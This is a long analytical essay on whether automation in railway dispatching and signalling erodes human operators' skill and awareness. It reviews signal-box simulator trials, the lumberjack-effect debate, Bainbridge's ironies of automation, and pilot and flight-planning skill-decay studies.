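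Balfe and colleagues tested ARS on a training simulator with six signallers from a large London signal box, all of whom had worked there for at least five years. They could not recruit more because the box was short of staff. Each signaller ran the same part of the timetable for 30 minutes under three arrangements. In the first, signallers set every route by hand. In the second, they could also use auto-routes, which send every arriving train along the same fixed path until the signaller cancels them. In the third, ARS was on. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station.

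| | By hand | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time using the trackerball, per 15 minutes | 389 s | 185 s | 108 s |
| Time sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

The signallers performed best with ARS, and all of them did at least reasonably well with it. Even after the platform closed, they found working with ARS easier than routing trains by hand on an undisturbed railway. The improvement in performance over auto-routes was small enough to be due to chance, and Balfe and colleagues suggested that auto-routes, the simpler system, might provide much of the benefit for less money.

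The workload figures do provide slight evidence of the out-of-the-loop problem. When the platform closed, workload rose more steeply with ARS than with the other arrangements. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers who had been watching suddenly had to get involved and take in more information. But signallers also had to place reminders to keep ARS away from the closed platform, and they spent far more time placing them than when they set the routes themselves. The experiment cannot separate the effort of controlling ARS from the effort of catching up.

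Sitting back also doesn't prove that a signaller has lost track of the traffic. The observers recorded posture, and a signaller can follow the trains while sitting back. The time spent sitting back also varied greatly between signallers. A test of situation awareness would have helped, but Balfe and colleagues decided against one because nobody had validated a way to measure it in railway work.

ARS also kept running throughout the experiment. The closure made its timetable wrong, which is a common problem, but the signallers never had to find and route every train in an area because ARS had stopped without warning. The experiment is good evidence that ARS helps on ordinary days and during a modest disruption, but it does not measure what happens after such a breakdown.

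### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Researchers disagree about whether automation that helps on ordinary days leads to worse performance when it fails. Wickens, who helped devise the division of control work into four functions, and several colleagues have argued that there is such a trade-off. They call it the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

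The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which statistically summarised 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also did later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

Because the experiments used different tasks and measures, the researchers compared rank orders. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by people's performance, and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

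$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Three systems make three pairs. If performance after a failure gets worse with more automation in two of the pairs and better in one, $\tau$ is $(1-2)/3$, or about −0.33. A value of −1 would mean that more automation always went with worse performance. The averages across the experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
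| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people took over by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tended to help while it worked and hurt when people had to take over. The evidence for the benefit is firmer than that for the harm, which comes from fewer experiments and varies more between them. The figures also give only the direction of an effect, so an experiment where people needed one extra second to recover counts as much as one where they needed an extra minute.

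Onnasch and her co-authors thought that the damage became much worse when a system chose the action as well as analysing the situation. Across six experiments that included this change, the average correlation with performance after taking over was −0.90. For dispatching, this would suggest that a program should forecast conflicts and leave the dispatcher to resolve them.

However, the figure rests on few experiments. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six measured how people performed after taking over. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, one of which they reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Two results from one laboratory justify a closer look at the line between analysis and choice, but they are too few to show that the danger begins there.

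Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. One of the few experiments with professionals, by Metzger and Parasuraman in 2005, used experienced air traffic controllers and a program that detected conflicts between aircraft. This study was the closest to a real air traffic control room, but it doesn't support the trade-off. In the meta-analysis, it shows no relation between automation and any of the measures, whether the program worked or failed. This doesn't rule out an effect on controllers, because the researchers entered every difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, and small experiments often miss real differences.

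Other researchers doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in a control room. Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 experiment, worried that individual studies of levels of automation gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning went further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind. In their view, the behaviour of a complex system emerges from the whole and cannot be deduced from experiments on simple tasks, so researchers should start by studying complex work and draw design principles from that.

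Dispatching illustrates their objection. A student in a laboratory task may have one display, one program and nobody to ask. A dispatcher has signallers, drivers and colleagues who call when something looks odd, and may learn from a call that the program has held a train. The student's results can't show whether these contacts would keep the dispatcher in touch with the traffic even when the software makes most of the decisions, or distract her from it.

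Jamieson and Skraaning supported their argument with results from professional operators in a realistic simulation of process control, the work of running an industrial plant. The expected trade-off did not appear. This is stronger evidence than a general doubt about laboratories, because the operators were doing their own job with the kind of equipment they know.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had not properly tested the effect. They argued that the chosen automation was unsuitable and that, without a measure of routine performance, the study could not show whether a benefit in routine work came with worse handling of failures. They also criticised how the study assessed situation awareness and thought it might have had too few participants to detect a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off.

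These are reasonable objections to the claim that the trade-off is absent from real control rooms, but they are not evidence that it is present there. The criticism about sample size also applies to many of the experiments that support the trade-off. Railway managers can safely assume that a signaller who has not been following the traffic will need time to catch up, but they have much less reason to assume that each further step of automation will add to that time.

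The software in the flight-planning and signalling experiments followed stated rules or used optimisation. If software based on machine learning made fewer but stranger mistakes, people might need to check its advice differently, and these results would be a poor guide to how often they would catch its errors.

A railway could settle part of the dispute for its own staff with the training simulator it already has. It would run ARS for an hour, switch it off without warning, and record how long signallers took to locate every train and how many trains they delayed in the next 20 minutes. A second group would set routes by hand for the same hour and then receive the same trains in the same positions. If the ARS group did worse at first but caught up once it had a full list of trains, its members would have lost track of the traffic but kept their skill.

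## The argument that automation erodes the skill it depends on

A signaller who watches route-setting software for ten years might forget how to set routes. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people who supervise an automated system tend to lose the abilities they need when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. By November 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper, according to Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*.

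Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation leaves people the cases it cannot handle.
2. Those cases demand skill and up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing.
3. Both depend on practice.
4. Automation removes the practice.
5. People are therefore least prepared when they are most needed.

Operators need regular practice over months and years to keep their skill, and practice within the last half-hour or so to know what the system is currently doing. An operator who loses this current knowledge has the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

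### Stopping instead of handing over

The first premise fails if the system can stop. Bainbridge accepted this where a shutdown is simple and cheap. She also thought people could not help with failures that develop within a few seconds. Those failures need a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

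Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or get a second check in time. Much transport planning allows this. For example, if the program that drafts next year's timetable breaks down, the planners can wait for the repair.

Vehicles that are already moving are a harder case, because an aircraft in the air cannot stop and a car can stop in the wrong place. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on machine learning, stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of them could freeze during an earthquake or a fire. Some had stopped in intersections and active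 lanes, which Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, took as evidence that the engineering standard for automated driving needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a safe state.

Stopping may also only postpone the handover. At Urda the trains stopped safely, and the danger came when people had to restart them.

### Better software and fewer hard cases

Engineers can also reduce the number of cases that the software cannot handle. If they continue to do so, so few may remain that the operators' skill hardly matters.

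But each improvement also gives operators less practice. Mica Endsley, who ran some of the experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem, calls this the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports her view that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over.

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of why an organisation might deliberately let its staff lose skill. The staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes goes out of service. Their skill fades without practice, and practice costs money. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to find while it is working, so an extra hour of practice is worth less. The organisation therefore pays for less practice, even though it bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill.

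| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so they don't predict how much skill any real workforce would lose. They do show that skill can fall as software improves even when operators are neither lazy nor overconfident.

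Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker still missed only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker. During interruptions, however, it missed 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Better software can therefore reduce the total number of errors while leaving people less prepared for its failures.

### What the hard cases demand

Bainbridge thought an operator who takes over from the automation needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process and ordinary actions may not correct it. She wrote that an experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions.

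Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, described a closely matching case, a cruise ship accident. The captain and a senior officer entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automated navigation system, which was conventional software. They then raised its steering limit, partly to silence alarms, and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, which made the swings worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

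The accident is better evidence that operators need to know a system's current settings than that they lose skill. The second mate did not know what settings the others had chosen. Investigators partly blamed inadequate training on such systems, but Strauch's account contains no evidence that the second mate had once steered better.

A simple fallback procedure can reduce the skill required. If every train must restart on sight at no more than 40 km/h, the driver does not have to work out which sections are clear. The equivalent in Gan and Gan's model is for staff to flag more sound work as suspect. If they flag 20% of it instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. Both approaches slow the service.

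Bainbridge replied that no set of procedures covers every possibility, so the operator still has to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Someone also has to recognise which procedure applies, and the restart at Urda went wrong at that step. But a cautious default rule is a good answer to this premise wherever the operator can accept the delay.

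### Skills that last

The third premise is too strong if it means that every unused skill fades. People may keep some abilities for years, and Bainbridge's claim was more specific. She wrote that physical skills first lose their refinement, the sense of how far to move a control and when. She compared the operator's knowledge to that of someone who passed a school examination and has not thought about the subject since.

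How quickly operators lose skill has to be measured, but it also matters which skills they keep. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A dispatcher's work depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

Even if operators keep their skills, their knowledge of the system's current state can be out of date within minutes. A workforce can also lose a skill that no individual has forgotten, as newcomers who never learned it replace experienced operators. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

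### Training in place of daily work

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, by practising on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a primitive simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. She thought much the same applied to "the cognitive skills of scheduling and diagnosis".

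NATS said training and standard procedures kept aircraft safe when its flight data system failed in September 2026. If the company is right, people can keep the ability to do a task after it is automated.

Simulations cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies instead of set responses. Training also costs money while the automation is working well and the expense looks unnecessary. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

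An organisation cannot wait for the failure and retrain then. Suppose that staff need a skill level of 1, that they keep 90% of their skill from one month to the next, and that new training takes four months to have any effect. (Gan and Gan use the same numbers without naming the unit of time.) Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 in the following three months. To be still at 1 in the last month before the training takes effect, they need to start at

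$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37$$

This assumes they learn nothing from working by hand during the breakdown. If they do learn from it, or if the repair takes only a day, they need a smaller margin.

Operators sometimes practise manual control on their own initiative. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

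### Whether automation is safer anyway

A railway manager could accept all of this and still say that automation prevents more accidents than it causes. Invented numbers show when that is true. Suppose that people working by hand make one serious error per 100,000 hours. The automation fails once per 10,000 hours, and the operator then mishandles a share $q$ of the failures. If each mishandled failure is as harmful as a serious error by hand, the two risks are equal when

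$$\frac{q}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.1$$

| Share of failures mishandled | Serious errors per 100,000 hours | Compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | half the risk |
| 0.1 | 1 | the same risk |
| 0.2 | 2 | twice the risk |

Suppose that the first operators have just come from manual work and mishandle one software failure in 20. Years later, they or their successors mishandle one in five. The software fails as often as before, but because operators have lost skill, a service that was twice as safe as manual work is now half as safe as manual work.

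The change would be hard to notice. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year encounters a failure about once every five and a half years. A company with 100 such operators has 18 failures a year. Its operators mishandle about one of these at first and three or four later. In any single year, managers could attribute the extra two or three to bad luck.

The same calculation limits Bainbridge's argument. If improved software fails once per 50,000 hours, the break-even share rises to 0.5, and the service is still safer than manual work when operators mishandle one failure in five. If the software fails less than once per 100,000 hours, automation is safer even if operators mishandle every failure. An automated system can therefore be safer overall than the one it replaced even if its operators are badly prepared for failures.

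A real comparison would need more than three numbers, because one software failure may affect every train in an area at once, while a dispatcher's slip usually affects one or two. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller method that includes the probabilities of missed failures and false alarms and the costs and benefits of each decision.

### What would refute the argument

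All four premises are empirical, and each may hold in one control room but not another. The conclusion follows only if nothing else, such as training, replaces the lost practice.

Records of past failures could refute the first premise for a particular system if they showed that the system always recovered by itself, or stopped and restarted without anyone making a decision that affected safety.

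The second premise would be wrong if newcomers with a written procedure and no briefing handled realistic failures as well as experienced staff who had been following the traffic.

To test the third claim, that the skill depends on regular practice, a railway could take dispatchers who had not planned by hand for a year, give them complete and correct information, and compare them with colleagues who plan by hand every day. If they did equally well, the claim would be false, at least over a year. The claim about current knowledge would be false if, when the software stopped without warning, people who had only been watching took over as well as those who had been doing the work.

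Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, came close to testing this. In their simulation, licensed nuclear crews had better situation awareness as the software did more, and they handled failures no worse. But Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the support software kept working. They added that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. The results count against the idea that more automation always leaves people less aware, but no crew had to take over from failed software.

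The fourth premise would fail if work and training records showed that staff still did the task often enough to keep their scores steady in unannounced tests. Organisations do not always keep such records. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit that found that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Testing the conclusion requires comparing how well people coped before and after the automation arrived. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed two qualifying flight tests on his first attempt at each and usually let the autopilot steer when he followed instrument guidance to a runway. In 1994 he let his speed fall too low on an approach to Columbus, Ohio, and the aircraft crashed. The automation had hidden a weakness he had from the start.

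The disruptions compared before and after automation also have to be equally hard. Suppose that dispatchers used to handle 90 easy disruptions a month with 99% success and 10 hard ones with 80%, which is about 97% overall. If software takes over the easy ones, the dispatchers' success rate drops to 80% even though they are as good as ever. To show that automation had left them less prepared, the railway would have to find that they now succeed in fewer than 80% of the hard disruptions.

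## Whether unused skills fade

If a railway found that its dispatchers resolve fewer hard disruptions than they used to, it would still not know why. The dispatchers may have become worse at planning by hand. Managers may have changed the job so that dispatchers no longer plan. Or experienced staff may have retired and left the work to newcomers who learned only to operate the software. All of these are deskilling, but they need different remedies. Refresher training can restore a skill someone once had, but it does little for a newcomer, who needs the full course, or for a dispatcher whose job no longer lets her change the plan.

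### Decay, redesign and never learning

Skill decay happens to a person. To detect it, researchers have to test the same people twice on the same task, without the automation, and compare them with people who kept practising in between. If group A relies on the software, group B works by hand, and the subscripts mark the first and second test, the loss caused by relying on the software is

$$(A_1 - A_2) - (B_1 - B_2)$$

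Suppose that group A, which relies on the software, falls from 80 points to 60, and group B, which works manually, falls from 80 to 75. Relying on the software explains 15 of the 20 points that group A lost. The other five come from something that affected both groups, such as a harder second test. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because people who are bad at manual work may otherwise choose the software.

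Researchers can detect a redesign of the job without testing anyone, by listing the decisions a dispatcher makes in a typical week before and after the software arrives. If she used to work out the order of trains and now accepts or rejects the order the program proposes, the job needs less skill, even if she could still do the old version perfectly.

A railway can find out whether newcomers never learned a skill by comparing their test scores with old scores from people who trained before the software arrived, taken at the same career stage, such as two years after qualifying. Comparing today's veterans with today's newcomers would confuse the effect of the software with that of 20 years' experience. Trainers could also randomly assign recruits to learn with or without the software, and later test how well they all do the work by hand.

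The average score of a whole workforce hides these differences. Imagine 100 dispatchers who score 80 in a manual test. Ten of them retire each year, and their replacements score 50. After five years the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 80 + 50 \times 50}{100} = 65$$

The average has dropped by 15 points although no individual has lost any skill.

A survey cannot show that anyone has lost a skill. People who always work with the software rarely find out how they would manage without it, and most have no earlier score to compare themselves with. A controller who agrees that manual skills are declining may be thinking of her own skills, her colleagues' or those of recent recruits.

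People also overrate their own skills. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots about their instrument flying and had them fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate on all five. Anyone who holds that certificate once met the standard, so the result suggests that their skills had faded. Measuring how much would require earlier scores from the same pilots.

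Surveys are more useful for finding out how often people work by hand and which decisions they still make.

### Flying by hand

Much of the measured evidence concerns airline pilots, whose autopilots and navigation computers are conventional software. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave such pilots a difficult manual flying task in a simulator, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them to be poor at it. Their performance depended more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their long-term manual experience. Airspeed control was among the abilities affected.

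In a 2010 journal article, Ebbatson and three colleagues reported how closely the pilots kept to the flight path and how often and how quickly they moved the controls. Two pilots may follow the same path, one with a few small corrections and the other with constant large ones, and only their control movements show the difference. In the study, the pilots' control movements were related to their very recent flying.

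This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Many airlines let pilots choose when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often.

Long-haul crews offer a better comparison, because their schedules give them little practice regardless of their preferences. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers from a large European airline in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They chose nearly all of the pilots at random, and the airline rostered them for the test, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. In the simulator, the autopilot failed during an approach to Munich, and the pilots had to land by hand. They followed the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the correct path to the runway. A cockpit scale shows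 any deviation in dots, and the licensing standard allows one dot.

| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Total flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings flown in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who exceeded one dot | 7 | 2 |

Seven of the nine pilots who exceeded the limit were captains. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to exceed it, chance alone would have produced seven or more captains about 5% of the time. The size of the errors is stronger evidence of a difference, since the captains' typical deviation was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically.

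The captains had flown more than four times as many hours, so total experience did not maintain their skill. But they were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, addressed the question of age by testing captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. They selected 126 pilots at random, divided them into four groups by rank and fleet, and had them all fly a similar approach by hand. Fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school, total flight hours or hours on the same type of aircraft.

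Both studies show the effect of too little practice, which can have causes other than automation. In the first study, the two types of aircraft had very similar cockpits and much the same automation, but the short-haul pilots landed more often. A long-haul pilot who makes three or four landings a month would also get little practice in an old, less automated aircraft.

### Keeping track of the flight

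A pilot flying without automation also has to know where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are right. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested these abilities separately from handling the controls. The 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flight hours. In a simulator, the experimenters took away the autopilot, then the display that shows pilots which control movements to make. In another part of the test, they took away the navigation computer, so pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and a paper chart.

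| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| *Flying an approach by hand* | |
| Staying on the sideways guidance | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Staying on the glide path | 2 of 16 pilots |
| Holding an assigned speed | 3 of 48 assignments |
| *Navigating without the computer* | |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
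| Finding the point where a failed landing must be abandoned | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

Only one pilot navigated the whole route without a recorded error. The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide on the next step, tasks the navigation computer normally does for them.

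The pilots had similar trouble with faulty instruments, and their ability to notice a problem had lasted better than their ability to diagnose it. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings and made the pilot's altimeter read wrongly. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off.

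Pilots also made mistakes when flying by hand. After an abandoned landing, when a lot happens at once, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without any aids and two of 32 with the guidance display on.

This study cannot prove that the pilots' skills faded, because nobody had tested them years earlier. All 16 said they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in their first training, and none practised it now, which fits with decay. But finding one's position from beacons may always have been harder than holding a speed. Pilots who at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings also did no better with the faulty instruments than those who never did, which counts against a simple explanation based on disuse.

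Hansman, an outside expert quoted by Inside Science, thought 16 pilots a reasonable number, since realistic simulator studies are expensive and hard to run.

The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots stay in practice by following the computer's work and lose the skill when they stop. This is plausible and would matter a great deal to dispatchers, who can also choose how closely they follow a program. Another explanation for the correlation, though, is that people whose minds wander make more mistakes on any task, whatever they have practised.

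An older experiment comes closer to measuring decay. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps and calculating in their heads.

Two studies found that hand-flying skill lasts, while the comparisons of long-haul and short-haul crews found that it erodes. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues allowed a smaller deviation of one dot. A pilot who drifts by a dot and a half has lost some precision but can still land. This matches Bainbridge's expectation that people who don't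 practise a physical skill lose its refinement first.

The wider research on forgetting supports the same division. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research on unused skills. According to Gan and Gan's summary, it found that such skills decay, and that they decay faster in thinking tasks than in physical ones, and faster where accuracy counts. Scheduling is vulnerable on both grounds, because it is almost all thinking and a single crew in the wrong city makes a roster unworkable.

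Gan and Gan also cite research on safety-critical jobs in which skill retention depended on the quality of the first training, on refreshers and on the complexity of the task, so no single rate of decay will fit every control room. A dispatcher who watches software all day also still sees trains, delays and conflicts, unlike someone who has stopped the work entirely.

### Planning a flight by hand

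The closest match to a scheduler's work is Katherine Volz's flight-planning experiment at Iowa State University, reported in *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018). Volz first asked experienced pilots how they plan a flight and which skills beginners find hardest. They named calculating and estimating, and Volz concluded that these skills were the most likely to fade.

One of her sample problems shows what the two skills involve. An aircraft flies at 165 knots through the air and has to follow a course of 300°. The wind blows from 240° at 38 knots. The pilot must work out which direction to point the aircraft and how fast it will move over the ground.

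The wind comes from 60° to the left of the course. To avoid drifting to the right, the pilot turns the nose to the left by an angle $\delta$, where

$$\sin\delta = \frac{38\,\sin 60^\circ}{165} \approx 0.20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \approx 11.5^\circ$$

The heading is therefore about 288.5°. Part of the wind also blows against the aircraft, so the speed over the ground is

$$165\cos 11.5^\circ - 38\cos 60^\circ \approx 162 - 19 = 143 \text{ knots}$$

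Pilots without a computer solve this on an E6-B, a circular slide rule with a rotating wind grid. A tablet program does the same calculation from typed numbers.

Now suppose the pilot types 060° for the wind instead of 240°. The tablet calculates correctly from the wrong wind direction and gives a ground speed of 181 knots. It predicts that a 500-nautical-mile flight will take 2 hours 46 minutes, when it will actually take 3 hours 30 minutes. A pilot who can estimate knows that a wind from ahead must bring the ground speed below 165 knots, so she sees that 181 is wrong. The pilots told Volz that they used automation for exact figures and checked them against a rough estimate, whereas inexperienced users may not question the output. Train dispatchers need the same ability to notice when a program forecasts that a heavy freight train will clear a junction in half the usual time.

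For the experiment, Volz recruited 59 students with no flight planning experience. They learned to use the slide rule and had to complete a practice test without errors before they began. Volz then randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. All the students came back every two weeks and answered six questions of the same kind with new numbers.

| Week | Manual group | Alternating group | Automation group |
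|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slide rule | slide rule | slide rule |
| 2 | slide rule | tablet | tablet |
| 4 | slide rule | slide rule | tablet |
| 6 | slide rule | tablet | tablet |
| 8 | slide rule | slide rule | slide rule |

The tablet ran an ordinary calculating program, with no optimiser or machine learning. In week 4, the automation group answered 97% of the questions correctly with the tablet, while the alternating group, using the slide rule again, answered 45% correctly.

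In week 8 all three groups used the slide rule. The manual group answered 50% correctly, the alternating group 47% and the automation group 38%. The automation group's score had fallen by an average of 40 percentage points since the first session, and the manual group's by 20. By the formula for decay, 20 points of the automation group's drop were due to relying on the tablet. The automation group also found the manual work more demanding at the end than at the start.

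This is better evidence than the pilot studies in one respect. The students were randomly assigned to groups, so those who used the tablet had not chosen it because they struggled with the slide rule or disliked it.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The difference between the two groups' declines was barely statistically significant, and their final scores did not differ significantly. Thirteen students dropped out before the end. The thesis also gives the automation group's first score as 95%, but its final score of 38% and decline of 40 points imply about 78%. Even at 78%, this group started ahead of the manual group, which fell by 20 points to 50%. About eight points of the 20-point difference between the declines therefore come from the automation group's higher first score, and only 12 from its lower final score.

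It is more surprising that most of the loss happened within two weeks, even among students who never touched the tablet, and that the next six weeks added much less. The manual group dropped to about half right by its second visit and then stayed roughly level. The other groups first returned to the slide rule after four and eight weeks, and scored 45% and 38% respectively.

This suggests that the students had never learned the method well. They had passed one practice test and received no feedback afterwards, so a student who misread the slide rule could keep misreading it. Real pilots and dispatchers discover many of their mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how beginners retain a new skill than of how experts lose an old one.

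The experiment also had no group that stayed away for eight weeks, so it could not show whether using the tablet slowed the forgetting, hastened it or made no difference. The result does support the narrower conclusion that getting answers from a tool is a poor substitute for practising the calculation.

Volz wrote that both calculation and estimation had degraded. But the score counted only correct answers, so it measured calculation. Students who could no longer estimate may have missed their own mistakes, though this is a guess. To measure estimation, an experimenter could show people a list of finished plans, some with an error like the reversed wind, and count how many errors they catch.

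Planning also involves more than arithmetic. The pilots whom Layton and colleagues tested in 1994 had to choose a route between storms and judge whether the forecast would hold, while Volz's students never chose a route. A dispatcher's hardest decisions are like those pilots' decisions, such as whether holding one train now will block three others in 20 minutes. In research on pilots who had been away from flying for one to two years, the skills of gathering information, combining it and estimating appeared more vulnerable than those of predicting, planning and communicating. If dispatchers are similar, they may keep their judgement about which train to hold but lose the quick estimates it depends on. However, the time away did not fully explain the losses in those pilots either.

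*An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reported preliminary results from the same experiment, so the planning evidence comes from one group of students rather than several independent studies.

### Controllers, signallers and train drivers

The evidence on traffic controllers is mostly opinion. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers for a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town. Her research started from incidents in South Africa, but respondents also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. In an article carried by allAfrica, she writes that they reported complacency, overreliance on automation and diminishing manual skills, and that automation failures increased their workload.

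Nobody tested these controllers' skills, so the survey shows only that they are worried. It cannot distinguish controllers who have forgotten how to work without the system from recruits who never learned. None of the respondents knew how their own operations already used artificial intelligence.

Some of the answers suggest that controllers still do a good deal of work by hand. Most said that their automated systems could not exchange data and that they worked around the limits with non-standard procedures or manual interventions. Many still prefer to write flight details on paper because typing slows them down when traffic is heavy. These habits can be dangerous, and Hendrikse reports that workarounds led to aircraft coming too close together. But a controller who regularly steps in by hand also gets some practice.

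Hendrikse started from a rise in reported accidents and incidents. In South Africa, accidents in general aviation (mostly private and other non-airline flying) were 69% higher in 2021–22 than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that controllers' skill or their automation was at fault, because flying was recovering from the pandemic and many such accidents have nothing to do with air traffic control.

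A large European rail project has studied grade of automation 2 (GoA2), in which trains drive themselves between stations while a driver watches from the cab. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) name deskilling as one of the risks of GoA2 in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. Drivers may lose the feel for speed control and the route knowledge they need when they take over from the automation. Decision-support software may also weaken the ability to make decisions in an emergency.

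Dressler and colleagues drew these risks from earlier literature and from discussions among human factors specialists. For the Iron Ore Line in Sweden, they compared drivers' present tasks with those expected under GoA2, and predicted more monitoring, boredom and loss of skill. The comparison is a sound way to identify how the job would change, but it cannot show that any driver's skill has decayed, because the drivers do not yet work under GoA2.

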